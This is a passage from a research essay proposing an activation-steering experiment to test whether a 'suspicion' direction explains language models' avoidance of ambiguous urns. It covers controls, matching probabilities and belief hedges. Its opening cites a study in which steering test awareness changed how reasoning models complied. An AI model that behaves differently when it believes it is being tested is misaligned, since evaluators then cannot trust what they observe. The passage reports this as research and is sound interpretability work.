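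Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered models towards or away from awareness of a test, which changed how they complied with requests. So at least one belief about the person behind the prompt can be strengthened or weakened inside a model, with visible effects on its behaviour. The nearest experiment with urn tasks, in *Sparks of Rationality*, steered Qwen3-4B towards sadness, which is a poor stand-in for suspicion.

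Nobody has published the corresponding experiment on suspicion. It could run as follows.

1. The researchers write pairs of short texts that differ only in whether another party gains when the reader loses. The texts concern sales, card games and negotiations, but no urns.
2. They average the model's activations over each half of the pairs. The difference between the two averages gives a direction for suspicion.
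3. They check this direction on urn prompts. It should respond when the filler's motive changes, but not when the prompt merely mentions a test or makes the mix less certain.
4. They find the model's matching probability for each colour.
5. They subtract the direction from the activations while the model reads the urn prompt, at several strengths, and find the matching probabilities again.
6. They repeat the previous step with a random direction of the same size, and with a direction for test awareness.

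Matching probabilities are a better measure than the share of known-urn choices because steering can make a model erratic, which moves the share towards 50 per cent but may leave the matching probabilities unchanged. The researchers should also check that the steered model still prefers a known 0.6 chance to a known 0.5.

Telling the model to trust whoever filled the urn would be simpler, but the model could just act as if it did. In *Sparks of Rationality*, prompts that told Qwen3 to act out an emotion led it to reason about the emotion, whereas adding a vector made the emotion influence the reasoning itself.

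If the matching probabilities rise from 0.4 to 0.5 for both colours only when the researchers subtract the suspicion direction, that would be good evidence that something like suspicion contributed to the avoidance. The model could still have a credal set, because a maxmin agent that allowed for a range of probabilities of cheating would show the same rise, as with the sealed urn.

The direction might also affect how the model uses its credal set. A maxmin agent whose set runs from 0.4 to 0.6 gives all the weight to 0.4. If steering makes the agent generally less pessimistic, so that it weights both ends equally, it values a bet at 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. It then stops avoiding the urn, although its set hasn't changed.

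Belief hedges could help separate these cases. The researchers would use an urn with three colours in unknown proportions and measure the indices *b* and *a* before and after steering. If the model had a sharp prior and suspected a cheat, removing the suspicion should bring both indices to zero. If steering only made the model less pessimistic about an unchanged credal set, *b* should fall to zero while *a* stays the same. The random direction is needed as a comparison here too, because *a* can also be positive when a model no longer distinguishes well between likely and unlikely events.

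If steering didn't change the choices, that would settle even less. The direction from sales and card games may not be the one that matters for urns, or the model may represent suspicion in a way that a single direction doesn't capture. Before counting this as evidence against suspicion, researchers would have to show that the same steering changes the model's choices where suspicion clearly matters, such as a bet against a dealer whom the prompt describes as a cheat.
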